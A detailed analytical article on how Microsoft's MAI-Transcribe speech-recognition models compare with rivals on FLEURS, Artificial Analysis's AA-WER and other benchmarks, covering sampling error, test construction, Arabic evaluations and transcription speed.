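Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe each beat MAI-Transcribe-1 in 10 of the 25 languages, and at least 6 languages were on both lists. If the two sets of wins were independent, the expected overlap would be 10 × 10 / 25 = 4. The larger overlap hints that MAI-Transcribe-1 was relatively weak in a particular group of languages, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

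The average is a poor guide for a customer who needs only one language, because in 14 of the 25 languages at least one of the three stronger rivals did better on FLEURS. Moneypenny repeats Suleyman's footnote and adds that the model came first on overall WER, but neither of them names the other 11 languages.

### The best average without the most wins

A model can have the lowest average error rate while coming first in a minority of languages, as long as its wins are by larger margins than its losses. The figures below are invented but roughly match the proportions in Microsoft's results. Model X beats each rival in three of the five languages, equivalent to 15 of 25, but comes first in only two.

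| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 | Language 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | **3.0%** | **4.0%** | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | **3.8%** |
| Model Y | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.8% | **3.7%** | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Z | 4.5% | 6.0% | **3.6%** | 6.5% | **3.9%** | 4.9% |

X wins by 1.5 to 2.5 points and loses by at most 0.4. A model could have the best average without coming first in any language, if it were a close second in all of them and each rival did badly in some.

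This is probably close to what happened in April, since Microsoft AI described the model's quality as consistent across the 25 languages. But the counts would also fit a pattern in which MAI-Transcribe-1 matched Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe in nearly every language, and very poor results in one or two languages worsened the rivals' averages. Distinguishing between the two requires the figures for each language.

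### How much a narrow win means

Counting the languages in which a model comes first gives a lead of 0.01 percentage points the same weight as a lead of 5 points. Handy's *best model by language*, a ranking from the makers of a speech-to-text program for personal computers, includes a lead that small. On the Japanese part of FLEURS, Whisper-large-v3 has a character error rate of 4.81%, and the faster large-v3-turbo has 4.82%. Japanese would count as a win for large-v3, although the difference is one character in 10,000.

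A different few hundred sentences might easily have reversed the order. This is sampling error, the part of a result that depends on which sentences and speakers happened to be in the test. With about 16,000 words per language, a 4% error rate has a margin of roughly ±0.3 percentage points.

When two models transcribe the same recordings, the words that both get wrong cancel out. Say that model A misses *b* words that B gets right, and B misses *c* words that A gets right. The difference between their error counts is *b* − *c*. If the models are equally good, each of these *b* + *c* words is as likely to count against one as against the other, like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the difference is

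SD(b − c) = √(b + c)

Suppose each model makes 640 errors and they share half of them. Then *b* and *c* are both about 320, and the standard deviation is √640, or about 25 words. That is 0.16 percentage points. It follows how often two equally good models would appear to differ by chance:

| Lead in one language | Difference in words | How often equally good models would differ by at least this much |
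|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 8 | 75% |
| 0.1 points | 16 | 53% |
| 0.2 points | 32 | 21% |
| 0.3 points | 48 | 6% |
| 0.5 points | 80 | 0.2% |

The real percentages are higher, because errors are not independent. One reader with an unfamiliar accent can cause dozens of errors, and up to three people read each sentence. Researchers usually deal with this by bootstrapping. They draw 350 sentences at random from the 350 in the test, allowing repeats, keep all the recordings of each sentence drawn, and score both models again. They repeat this a thousand times and count how often the models' ranking reverses. Microsoft's text gives no margins of error for any language.

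Some of the wins could also be due to chance. If MAI-Transcribe-1 and a rival were equally accurate and each language were a coin toss, MAI-Transcribe-1 would win at least 15 of the 25 about 21% of the time. The win counts alone are therefore weak evidence that it was more accurate than Scribe v2 or GPT-Transcribe. The evidence against Gemini is far stronger, since the chance of winning at least 22 languages this way is about 1 in 13,000. The chance of winning all 25, as it did against Whisper, is about 1 in 34 million.

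Chance affects an average over 25 languages much less than a result in one. If the standard deviation of a difference is 0.16 points in each language, it is 0.16/√25, or about 0.03 points, in the average. The true value is somewhat larger because of the clustering and because all the languages share the same translated sentences. Even so, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a lead of 0.2 points in the average, though it could easily explain the same lead in Polish alone. The statistical evidence for Microsoft's claim to the lowest average is therefore stronger than the evidence for its 11 first places. This calculation does not account for faulty references or a model's familiarity with FLEURS, whose effects do not shrink as the sample grows.

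### Which Gemini and which GPT

Microsoft's launch pages disagree on whether the Google model that it beat in 22 languages was Gemini 3.1 Flash or Flash-Lite. VentureBeat used both names, with the same count of 22, so there was probably one model under two names. Besides Microsoft AI's launch post, there is further evidence for Flash-Lite:

- The June model card, which repeats the comparison with more languages, has "Google Gemini-flash-lite".
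- In Microsoft AI's June post, the text description of the chart includes "3.1 Flash Lite". The description looks machine-made and is badly garbled (it attributes this model to OpenAI and turns Scribe v2 into "Sonix v2"), but the version number presumably came from the chart.
- Developers did use Flash-Lite for this kind of work. In *Audio transcription regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, one team reports a WER of 6.19% for gemini-3.1-flash-lite on 50 French radiology dictations, and 21.97% for its official replacement.

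"Gemini 3.1 Flash" was most likely a careless short form, since Google's full-size Flash model at the time seems to have been Gemini 3 Flash. *语音转文本 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a ranking of speech-to-text services by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists Gemini 3 Flash next to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This makes the 22 wins less impressive, because Google already had a stronger model available. On the day of the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of MAI-Transcribe-1 on its English test. Microsoft included 3.1 Pro in a FLEURS comparison in September, where it came close to the much improved MAI-Transcribe-2. If Microsoft had included it in April, MAI-Transcribe-1 might not have had the lowest average.

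"GPT-Transcribe" most likely meant gpt-4o-transcribe, which OpenAI introduced in March 2025. Microsoft AI's June post and the Azure AI labs page both list GPT-4o-Transcribe among the rivals, while the June model card lists only "OAI-transcribe". These pages appeared two months after the launch and otherwise list the same competitors, apart from Whisper. Microsoft could have used the smaller GPT-4o Mini Transcribe in April, but nothing suggests that it did. If the model was gpt-4o-transcribe, it was a year old when it beat Microsoft's in 10 languages.

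Suleyman wrote that MAI-Transcribe-1 ranked first in 11 languages, but that ranking included only five models. Microsoft did not compare its model with the open-source models that Cohere and Mistral had recently released, which The Decoder noted at the launch performed at a similar level. Another open model, Fun-ASR-MLT-Nano, has a character error rate of 2.32% in Handy's Japanese ranking, less than half of Whisper-large-v3's 4.81%.

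### Later versions on FLEURS

Microsoft's headline average error rate rose after April, from 3.8% to 4.86% for MAI-Transcribe-1.5 and then to 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2, because each model covered more languages than the last and Microsoft averaged over all of them. On the 25 most-used languages, the error rate fell with each new model, according to the labs page and a table that PyTorchKR copied from Microsoft's model page.

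| Model | Release in 2026 | Average over the top 25 languages | Average over the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | April | 3.8% or 3.9% | – |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | June | 3.7% | 4.86% (43 languages) |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | September | 3.4% | 5.2% (60 languages) |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | December | – | 4.5% (64 languages) |

The average word error rate across the 25 languages fell by 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points from MAI-Transcribe-1 to MAI-Transcribe-2. With 16,000 words per language, that is an average of about 65 to 80 fewer errors per language.

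It is possible to estimate how the models did on the added languages alone. If the average is *m* over the original *n* languages and *M* over all *N*, then

average over the added languages = (N·M − n·m) / (N − n)

The languages added to the original 25 have an estimated average error rate of about 6.5% for both MAI-Transcribe-1.5, (43 × 4.86 − 25 × 3.7) / 18, and MAI-Transcribe-2, (60 × 5.2 − 25 × 3.4) / 35. This estimate assumes that the "top 25" stayed the same, which Microsoft has not confirmed. The added languages had error rates nearly twice as high as the original ones, and their share of the average grew from 42% in June to 58% in September, which raised the average even as the models improved.

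A recogniser's accuracy can vary greatly between languages, even within one country. Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report*, a test of recognisers in 14 Indian languages, gives Scribe v2 an error rate of 5.9% in Hindi and 19.6% in Telugu. The test is not FLEURS and has its own scoring method, so these rates are only an illustration. If a model had an error rate of 3.8% in each of 25 languages, replacing one of them with a language at 19.6% would raise the average to 4.4%. Telugu was one of the 18 languages Microsoft added in June.

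MAI-Transcribe-2.5 reduced the average word error rate again, despite adding five languages. IT之家's *全球最佳转录AI模型* (2026) reports a 23% cut in the 60 languages that Microsoft already supported. If that refers to FLEURS and to September's 5.2%, the average over those 60 is now about 4.0%. The four new languages in the average (Serbian, the fifth, is excluded) would then have to average roughly 12% for the overall figure to be 4.5%. Rounding alone could move this rough estimate by nearly two percentage points either way. The starting point is also uncertain, because Microsoft AI's product page *MAI Transcribe 2* mentions an intermediate version 2.1 without giving its score.

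#### The rivals' scores

The June model card gives the rivals' averages over 43 languages. For September, *微软最强转录 AI 模型* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports two scores for each model over 60 languages. For one score, the tester told the model the language in advance, and for the other, the model had to detect it.

| Developer | 43 languages, June | 60 languages, September, language given | 60 languages, September, language detected |
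|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.86% (version 1.5) | 5.2% (version 2) | 5.2% (version 2) |
| ElevenLabs | 5.53% (Scribe v2) | – | – |
| Google | 5.63% (Flash-Lite) | 5.3% (3.1 Pro) | 5.8% (3.1 Pro) |
| OpenAI, paid model | 5.73% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| OpenAI, Whisper-large-v3 | – | 22.8% | 23.5% |

In June, Microsoft's model made 12% fewer errors than its closest rival, Scribe v2, a lead of 0.67 points. A lead that large over 43 languages is well beyond sampling error, so version 1.5 was the most accurate of the four on this benchmark. Microsoft AI also claimed that supplying a list of keywords reduces errors on FLEURS by up to a further 30%. That figure is not comparable with the others, because the list gives the model some of the words in the audio in advance, and Microsoft did not explain how it chose them.

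In September, Microsoft's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro depended heavily on whether the models had to detect the language. MAI-Transcribe-2 did equally well either way, but Gemini did half a point worse with detection, so Microsoft led by 0.6 points with detection and only 0.1 when the language was set. Microsoft AI used the detected-language results in its model card. That is fair for a customer with recordings in many unknown languages, but a customer who knows that all the calls are in German can set the language, and with the language set the two models were nearly level on average.

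In *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), Microsoft said it had also beaten Scribe v2 and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, but 杨's article has no scores for them. For version 2.5, Microsoft said it beat Scribe v3, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, GPT-Transcribe and Whisper, but gave only its own model's average in the text.

OpenAI's paid model went from 0.9 points behind Microsoft in June to more than 5 points behind in September. If it was the same model and Microsoft scored it the same way, its average error rate in the 17 added languages, which include Armenian, Kazakh, Nepali and Swahili, was about 22%. A few languages in which Whisper fails completely probably raise its average a lot. Pattnayak measured an error rate of 113% for Whisper in Odia, which alone would add 1.9 points to a 60-language average.

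A longer list of languages can therefore change the gap between two models as well as their averages. Microsoft averages over the languages its newest model supports, so each expansion adds languages for which Microsoft has just prepared its model but competitors may not have prepared theirs. This was less of a problem in the April comparison, because its 25 languages are mostly widely spoken and well resourced, and rivals such as Whisper, which launched with 99 languages, had supported them for years.

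## Accuracy on tests run by other organisations

Artificial Analysis tests commercial AI models through the same interfaces that customers pay for. On the day Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-1, Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth on AA-WER, its index for English, with a word error rate of 3.0%. Microsoft AI (2026) announced the model that day as the world's most accurate for its 25 languages. Both can be true because AA-WER covers only English, uses different kinds of speech and includes more rivals.

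No other organisation seems to have published a score for MAI-Transcribe-1. The other outside tests used its successors or a different Microsoft service.

### How Artificial Analysis builds AA-WER

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in February 2026, six weeks before Microsoft's launch. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes about eight hours of English audio in three sets:

| Set | Content | Recordings | Length of each | Total | Weight |
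|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Requests to voice agents and similar speech, read aloud | 469 | 8–109 seconds | 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli-Cleaned-AA | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 | 5–38 seconds | 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22-Cleaned-AA | Company earnings calls | 6 | 14–22 minutes | 115 minutes | 25% |

Artificial Analysis made AA-AgentTalk because it knew of no public test set in which people talk to voice agents. Participants from 17 accent groups read prepared prompts on their own devices, most often into a laptop's built-in microphone. About 30% of the recordings have background noise. In one recording, a caller who is behind on payments starts to give an account number, gets the letters wrong, apologises and begins again. Participants could correct their transcripts to match what they had said. Staff then cut about 1,300 recordings down to 469 and checked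 every transcript by hand. The company keeps the set private, so developers can't train on it.

The other two sets are public, and Artificial Analysis corrected mistakes in their reference transcripts. One VoxPopuli reference, for example, had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries". The company dropped a third public set, AMI-SDM, which contains meetings recorded with a single distant microphone, because correcting its many faulty references would have required too many judgement calls. As a result, the index contains no ordinary meetings, although Microsoft recommends its model for transcribing them.

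Cleaning the reference transcripts changed the scores by more than most models differ from each other. The average WER fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. On VoxPopuli, the WER of Voxtral Small, from the French company Mistral, fell by 4.6 points, from about 6.4% to 1.8%, so roughly 70% of its apparent errors were faults in the references. Only Google's Chirp 2 did worse on the corrected VoxPopuli transcripts, where its WER rose by 1.4 points. It may have learned the quirks of the official transcripts, as some models did in the experiments by Lebryk and colleagues, but there could be other reasons.

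Before scoring, the software normalises the text with an extended version of OpenAI's English rules. The additions fix some of the number problems that Kacprzak and Fraś described, so that "1405 553 272" and "1405553272" count as the same. Within each set, Artificial Analysis weights the WER of each recording by its length, which stops hundreds of short clips from outweighing a few long calls. It then combines the three results:

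AA-WER = 0.5 · AgentTalk + 0.25 · VoxPopuli + 0.25 · Earnings22

Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) gives that model's results on each test set, which illustrate the weighting: 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 2.4%. The six earnings calls contribute 1.0 of the 2.4 percentage points, as much as all 469 AgentTalk recordings.

Artificial Analysis describes confidence intervals for its test of speaker labelling but none for AA-WER. Assuming 150 words a minute, the sets contain about 37,000, 18,000 and 17,000 words, so a score near 3% would have a margin of roughly ±0.13 points if errors were independent. The true margin is larger, partly because a quarter of the score depends on six calls, so a difference of 0.1 points between two models means very little.

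### Why it came first on FLEURS and fourth on AA-WER

Artificial Analysis ranked ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 first on April 2, with an error rate of 2.3%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its "High" setting, and Voxtral Small each had 2.9%. MAI-Transcribe-1 followed with 3.0%, a 0.1-point difference that could easily be chance. It made about 30% more errors than Scribe v2, which is too large a difference to be chance.

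Much of the drop from first on FLEURS to fourth on AA-WER comes from which models were compared. Microsoft's FLEURS comparison left out Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small. Of the four models it included, only Scribe v2 beat MAI-Transcribe-1 on AA-WER, so against those four MAI-Transcribe-1 would have ranked second in English.

MAI-Transcribe-1 could lose to Scribe v2 on one test and beat it on the other because the tests cover different languages. English is one of 25 languages in the FLEURS average, so it contributes 4% of the result. If MAI-Transcribe-1 were also 0.7 points worse than Scribe v2 in English on FLEURS, its average lead would shrink by less than 0.03 points.

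The two tests also use different kinds of speech. FLEURS consists of encyclopedic sentences read aloud in recordings of at most 30 seconds, while AA-WER includes account numbers, brand names, technical jargon and calls of up to 22 minutes in which people talk over each other. Both tests include read speech, because the AgentTalk participants in AA-WER were also reading, so the difference is not simply between read and spontaneous speech. A model could do well on the read speech in both tests and still struggle with AA-WER's earnings calls. Artificial Analysis did not give separate results for each set in its launch-day report on MAI-Transcribe-1, so it isn't clear which set lowered the model's overall accuracy.

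Finally, AA-WER has cleaner reference transcripts. Faulty ones add errors for nearly every model, which makes good models look more alike than they are. Fourth place on AA-WER isn't evidence that Microsoft tuned MAI-Transcribe-1 to FLEURS. A model tuned that way would be expected to rank lower here, because the private half of AA-WER gives no advantage to a model that has learned the patterns of a public benchmark. But the different rivals and the focus on English would be enough to lower its rank without any such tuning.

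### A possible revision to 2.6%

In June, Microsoft AI published a table comparing MAI-Transcribe-1 with version 1.5. The table's text description lists an overall WER of 2.6%, not 3.0%, for MAI-Transcribe-1 and 2.4% for version 1.5.

Artificial Analysis did change its scoring in between. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* lists two revisions, in April and May 2026, which made the normaliser accept more harmless variations. For example, "hard-coded" now matches "hardcoded", and "negative twelve percent" matches "-12%". Such changes lower the scores of models that were losing points over formatting. Artificial Analysis' *Azure Speech Service*, a comparison page, shows how the April leaders stood under the revised rules in early December:

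| Model | April 2 | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 2.3% | 2.18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (High) | 2.9% | 2.82% |
| Voxtral Small | 2.9% | 2.77% |
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 3.0% | no longer listed |

These three fell by only about 0.1 points each, so a fall of 0.4 for MAI-Transcribe-1 would be unusual. The model may have written codes, hyphens and units in ways the old rules penalised more heavily. Microsoft could also have changed the service after launch. The way a company runs a model can greatly affect its score. Whisper-large-v3 scores 4.07% on one hosting company's service and 10.06% on another's, though its weights are public.

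A third possibility is that the 2.6% is wrong. The post's description of another chart is garbled, and this chart's description lists both models as taking 53 seconds to transcribe an hour of audio, while the post gives under 15 seconds for version 1.5. The 3.0% figure is safer because it comes directly from Artificial Analysis. If 2.6% is correct, MAI-Transcribe-1 was more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small under the revised rules, and behind only Scribe v2 among the four models.

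The uncertainty also makes it unclear how much version 1.5 improved. A drop from 3.0% to 2.4% would mean 20% fewer errors, but a drop from 2.6% would mean 8% fewer. In its June model card, Microsoft AI attributes the lower AA-WER to better noise robustness and targeted quality work. If the 2.6% figure is right, two-thirds of the apparent gain since April came from something else, most likely the new scoring rules.

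### The successors on the same index

Microsoft's position improved with each of the next two releases:

| Model | AA-WER at release | Rank at release |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 (April) | 3.0% | 4th |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | 2.4% | 3rd |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | 2.0% | 2nd |

In June, Artificial Analysis ranked version 1.5 behind Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview, at 1.7%, and Scribe v2, at 2.2%. Version 1.5 came second on the parliamentary speeches and fourth on the earnings calls, which are both public sets, and fifth on AgentTalk, which is private. Earlier exposure to public test material would produce this pattern, but the rankings are weak evidence of it because AgentTalk also has a different vocabulary.

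Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Transcribe-2 ranked second at its release in September. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed it as tied for third with a model from China Telecom, both at 2.0%. Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview was still first with 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' new Scribe v3 with 1.9%. Services from Zoom, Mistral, ElevenLabs and SpaceXAI scored between 2.1% and 2.3%. Each score has a margin of at least 0.1 points, so the order within this group could easily change on a different eight hours of audio.

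Artificial Analysis ranks streaming models separately. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming ranked first among them with an error rate of 2.5%, according to Microsoft AI's product page. That is half a percentage point worse than the batch version of MAI-Transcribe-2.

Microsoft gave no AA-WER figure when it released MAI-Transcribe-2.5 on December 3, but it wrote that the model was more accurate on Artificial Analysis than several rivals. If those rivals include Scribe v3, as the wording suggests, MAI-Transcribe-2.5's score must be below 1.95%.

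### Unscripted conversation in 21 languages

A test by DavidAI, a company that supplies speech data to AI developers, uses real, unscripted conversations between native speakers of 21 languages. FLEURS also covers many languages, but its recordings are all read speech. AA-WER includes several kinds of speech, all in English. Microsoft reported that MAI-Transcribe-2.5 ranked first on DavidAI's test, and third on the company's separate ranking for working out who said what. Microsoft AI also says that its transcription model leads a benchmark called DAI-ASR-I18N, which is probably the same multilingual test.

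This is better evidence than FLEURS for someone who wants to transcribe meetings or phone calls in several languages. But Microsoft gave only the rank, not the error rates, so a customer can't tell how far ahead version 2.5 was or how many words it gets wrong in ordinary conversation. Version 2.5 also came out eight months after MAI-Transcribe-1, so its result is weak evidence of the original's accuracy.

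### GigaSpeechBench

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an academic test, gives some idea of how large those error rates can be. It contains 690 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from YouTube, transcribed by a professional annotation company. It includes recordings with background noise and occasional overlapping voices, as long as the main speaker is intelligible. The test covers 14 languages and regional varieties with 20 hours each, plus Chinese dialects, English accents, specialist vocabulary, and the speech of children and older adults.

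The Microsoft system in the test was Azure Speech, the company's older recognition service. The paper names no MAI-Transcribe model, and its results make it very unlikely that the system tested was MAI-Transcribe-1, although that model also ran inside Azure Speech. Tu and colleagues also ran every system on FLEURS, where "Azure" had a higher error rate than Whisper-large-v3 in Arabic, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Japanese and Korean. MAI-Transcribe-1 beat Whisper in all six languages in Microsoft's own comparison.

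The study still shows how far a good FLEURS score carries over to natural speech. Each cell below gives the error rate on FLEURS, followed by the rate on the YouTube recordings. The Japanese and Korean figures are character error rates.

| | Azure Speech | Whisper-large-v3 | GPT-4o Transcribe | Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 10.4% → 25.5% | 6.2% → 27.4% | 4.1% → 38.0% | 2.9% → 22.9% |
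| Vietnamese | 8.6% → 11.0% | 7.9% → 18.2% | 3.9% → 29.2% | 2.7% → 10.5% |
| Thai | 8.7% → 15.7% | 8.6% → 27.0% | 5.9% → 48.8% | 6.3% → 13.9% |
| Japanese | 6.3% → 27.5% | 5.3% → 39.3% | 3.5% → 44.3% | 2.4% → 30.0% |
| Korean | 6.1% → 13.1% | 4.7% → 18.5% | 4.2% → 41.3% | 3.8% → 11.8% |

Every system did worse on YouTube speech than on FLEURS, some by a factor of ten. The order also changed, which matters more for Microsoft's claim. In all eight languages for which Tu and colleagues give results, Azure Speech lost to both Whisper and GPT-4o Transcribe on FLEURS but beat both on YouTube speech. Chance can't explain this, since the YouTube test has about seven times as much audio per language as FLEURS. Scribe v2 did comparatively well on both tests, so FLEURS has some value as a guide. But MAI-Transcribe-1's lead over GPT-Transcribe and Whisper on FLEURS doesn't establish that it would have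 led in conversation.

A low AA-WER doesn't reliably predict low error rates on other tests either. Scribe v2 scores 2.2% on that index, but its error rates on the six English accents in GigaSpeechBench ranged from 11.8% to 36.4%, with the highest on Scottish. Whisper-large-v3 did better than Scribe v2 on all six accents, although Artificial Analysis finds that it makes nearly twice as many errors as Scribe v2, or more. Differences in how the models transcribe hesitations and false starts may partly explain this.

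### Two tests in Arabic

Arabic was one of MAI-Transcribe-1's original 25 languages, and two studies from late 2026 tested MAI-Transcribe-2 on it. The larger, *Sada-ASR* (2026), compares twelve systems on 53,597 clips of Modern Standard Arabic and eight dialects. MAI-Transcribe-2 had the second-lowest WER, at 13.51%, behind the system the paper introduces, at 11.69%. The gap was 1.83 points, with a 95% interval of 1.72 to 1.93.

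Formatting accounts for some of that gap. MAI-Transcribe-2 writes numbers as digits and English words in Latin letters, and users can't turn off either behaviour. In 9.23% of the clips, its output had digits where the reference had none. Its average WER over the eight dialects was 2.61 times its WER in Modern Standard Arabic. It beat the paper's own system by 1.91 points in Lebanese, and in Syrian both had a WER of about 20%.

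The second study gives a less favourable result from far less data. Abdelkhalik (2026), in *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, tested 15 recognisers on a public sample of Saudi call-centre dialogue. The sample has 92 clips, totalling 854 words and just over eight minutes of audio. The clips come from two one-sided recordings, so there were probably only two speakers. One of three recognisers drafted each transcript, and Abdelkhalik, a native speaker of Arabic, corrected the draft without knowing which one had produced it. Because a corrected draft could still favour the recogniser that produced it, he compared each system with his own only on clips that neither had drafted. That left 61 clips for the commercial systems below.

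| System | WER | CER | Lead over Abdelkhalik's system, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Transcribe | 18.84% | 8.14% | 11.05 (6.14 to 16.17) |
| Google Chirp 3 | 26.50% | 9.78% | 3.39 (−1.48 to 8.17) |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 27.28% | 9.12% | 2.61 (−1.88 to 6.63) |
| Abdelkhalik's system | 29.89% | 11.30% | – |

GPT-Transcribe is OpenAI's newer model. The older GPT-4o Transcribe, which is probably the one Microsoft compared with MAI-Transcribe-1 in April, had a WER of 38.65% on the same clips.

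The intervals compare each system with Abdelkhalik's own, so they don't directly test the 8.4-point difference between GPT-Transcribe and MAI-Transcribe-2, but their widths imply standard errors of about 2.6 and 2.2 points. If the errors in the two comparisons were independent, the standard error of the 8.4-point difference would be √(2.6² + 2.2²), or about 3.4 points, and its 95% interval would run from roughly 2 to 15 points. The true interval is probably narrower, because both comparisons use the same baseline. GPT-Transcribe was very likely better on these recordings, but two recordings are too few to establish how the models compare on Gulf Arabic calls in general.

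The character error rates (CER), at 9.12% against 8.14%, suggest a smaller gap than the word error rates (WER) do. Many of the words that MAI-Transcribe-2 got wrong must have been off by only a letter or two. When Abdelkhalik converted the clips to telephone quality, MAI-Transcribe-2's WER fell to 24.32% and its CER was level with GPT-Transcribe's at 9.1%. Poorer sound shouldn't make transcription easier, so the three-point drop in WER is a sign that results on 61 clips are unstable.

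Formatting may have worsened MAI-Transcribe-2's score here as well. Abdelkhalik's normaliser doesn't convert between digits and spelled-out numbers, and it deletes Latin letters, so both of the patterns described in *Sada-ASR* could count as errors. In English, where Artificial Analysis's rules allow for such differences, the ranking is reversed, with an AA-WER of 2.04% for MAI-Transcribe-2 and 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe.

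## Batch transcription speed

At launch, Microsoft reported that MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribed complete recordings 2.5 times as fast as Azure Fast, but it gave no absolute speed for either service. Artificial Analysis measured the model on the same day and found that it transcribed about 69 seconds of audio per second. At that rate, an hour-long recording takes about 52 seconds.

### Speed factor, latency and throughput

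Latency is how long a customer waits between sending a recording and receiving the transcript. The speed factor is the length of the recording divided by the latency. Throughput is the amount of audio a system transcribes in a given time across all its customers.

Suppose a company has many one-hour recordings, and one GPU can transcribe a recording in 60 seconds. The company could buy three more GPUs, or it could make the one it has work on several recordings together:

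| Set-up | Latency | Speed factor | Hours of audio transcribed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, one recording at a time | 60 s | 60x | 60 |
| Four GPUs, each with its own recording | 60 s | 60x | 240 |
| Four GPUs sharing each recording | 15 s | 240x | 240 |
| One GPU, eight recordings together | 120 s | 30x | 240 |

Giving each of four GPUs its own recording quadruples throughput but doesn't shorten the wait for a transcript. If the four GPUs share each recording, the wait falls to 15 seconds, with no further gain in throughput. Running eight recordings together on one GPU also quadruples throughput but doubles the wait. Batching this way could suit a company with a million archived calls, but not someone waiting for meeting notes.

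For any one recording, a higher speed factor means lower latency. Between recordings of different lengths, the one with the longer wait can have the higher speed factor, because every request has some fixed delay, such as the trip across the network. If that delay is *c* seconds and the service then processes audio at *r* times real time, a recording of *L* seconds has a speed factor of

F = L / (c + L/r)

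A speed factor means little without the length of the recording, because a delay lowers it more for short clips. With a delay of 1 second and a processing rate of 100x, a ten-second clip takes 1.1 seconds to transcribe, a speed factor of 9x, while an hour of audio takes 37 seconds, a speed factor of 97x.

Artificial Analysis includes network time in its measurements. It takes four measurements at random times within 24 hours, and its published charts show the median over the past week. Its methodology does not give the length of the recordings it uses to measure speed.

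### Azure Fast

Microsoft released a preview of Azure Fast in July 2024. *Fast Transcription Public Preview in Azure AI Speech* (ArcherZ, 2024) reports that the preview ran on GPUs and typically transcribed a 20-minute file in less than a minute, a speed factor above 20.

The 2.5-times figure compares MAI-Transcribe-1 with Azure Fast, which handles one file per request. Microsoft's *Azure Speech Speech to text* lists Azure Fast alongside a real-time service for live audio and a service for large volumes of recordings, which Microsoft confusingly calls "batch transcription".

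Microsoft's *Use the fast transcription API with Azure Speech in Foundry Tools* describes how a request works:

1. The developer's program sends the audio file, or a public link to it, with settings such as the language and whether to label the speakers.
2. The service merges stereo channels into one, unless the developer asks for separate transcripts.
3. If the developer has not set a language, the service identifies it. Microsoft recommends setting one, because this improves accuracy and reduces the wait.
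4. The service transcribes the recording and returns the full text, with the start time and length of each phrase and word.

The service is synchronous, so the transcript arrives as the reply to the original request. With an asynchronous service, the program submits a job and checks later whether it has finished. Azure Fast accepts files shorter than five hours and smaller than 500 MB. When requests arrive faster than Microsoft can add capacity, the service rejects some of them and the program has to try again.

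According to Microsoft's documentation, MAI-Transcribe-1 used the same web address as Azure Fast, and developers selected it by changing the model setting in the request. Uploading a file should therefore have taken about as long with either service, so most of the difference in speed presumably came from the models and their hardware.

### The 2.5-times figure

Microsoft AI did not give the length of the recordings behind the 2.5-times figure, the region of the servers or how busy they were, and any of these could change the ratio. A faster model's advantage would be much smaller on short clips, where the fixed delay takes up more of the total time. Region matters because Azure Fast was slower in some places, according to ArcherZ, while MAI-Transcribe-1 initially ran only in the eastern and western United States. MAI-Transcribe-1 was also new and in preview, so it may have had few users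 competing for its GPUs, whereas Azure Fast had been serving customers for well over a year.

The 2.5x figure is at least plausible. Dividing the independently measured 69x by 2.5 gives about 28x for Azure Fast, which fits the speed of more than 20x implied by ArcherZ's 20-minute example. When Microsoft announced Azure Fast, it put the speed at up to 40x, or ten minutes of audio in 15 seconds, and it was still using the 15-second example in October 2025. If Azure Fast normally ran at 40x, MAI-Transcribe-1 should have reached 100x, but "up to" describes a best case, so a usual speed of 28x is compatible with both figures. This is only a loose consistency check, since any speed between 50x and 100x for MAI-Transcribe-1 would have passed it.

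Artificial Analysis has measured Azure's own recogniser directly, but the available results are for later versions. It listed the September version at 149x in late November and the November version at 158x in early December. Both are more than twice as fast as MAI-Transcribe-1 was in April. Microsoft has probably made its older service, Azure Fast, several times faster since then, which would mean that MAI-Transcribe-1's 2.5-times advantage did not last the year. If Azure Fast was already that fast in April, Microsoft's claim was badly wrong.

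### How fast the rivals were

In April, MAI-Transcribe-1 was the fastest of the five most accurate models on the Artificial Analysis index. Scribe v2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small were all more accurate in English, so all three must have been slower than 69x. The launch-day report did not give their speeds. The tables from late November and early December are a rough guide to them, and also show how much the figures can change in about a week:

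| Model | Late November | Early December | Time per hour of audio, early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 86x | 99x | 36 s |
| Voxtral Small | 63x | 62x | 58 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (High) | 9x | 9x | 6 min 44 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92x | 98x | 37 s |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 41x | 40x | 90 s |
| Nova-3 (Deepgram) | 564x | 827x | 4 s |
| Whisper-large-v3 on Together AI | 289x | 259x | 14 s |
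| Whisper-large-v3 on Replicate | 2.7x | 3.1x | 19 min |

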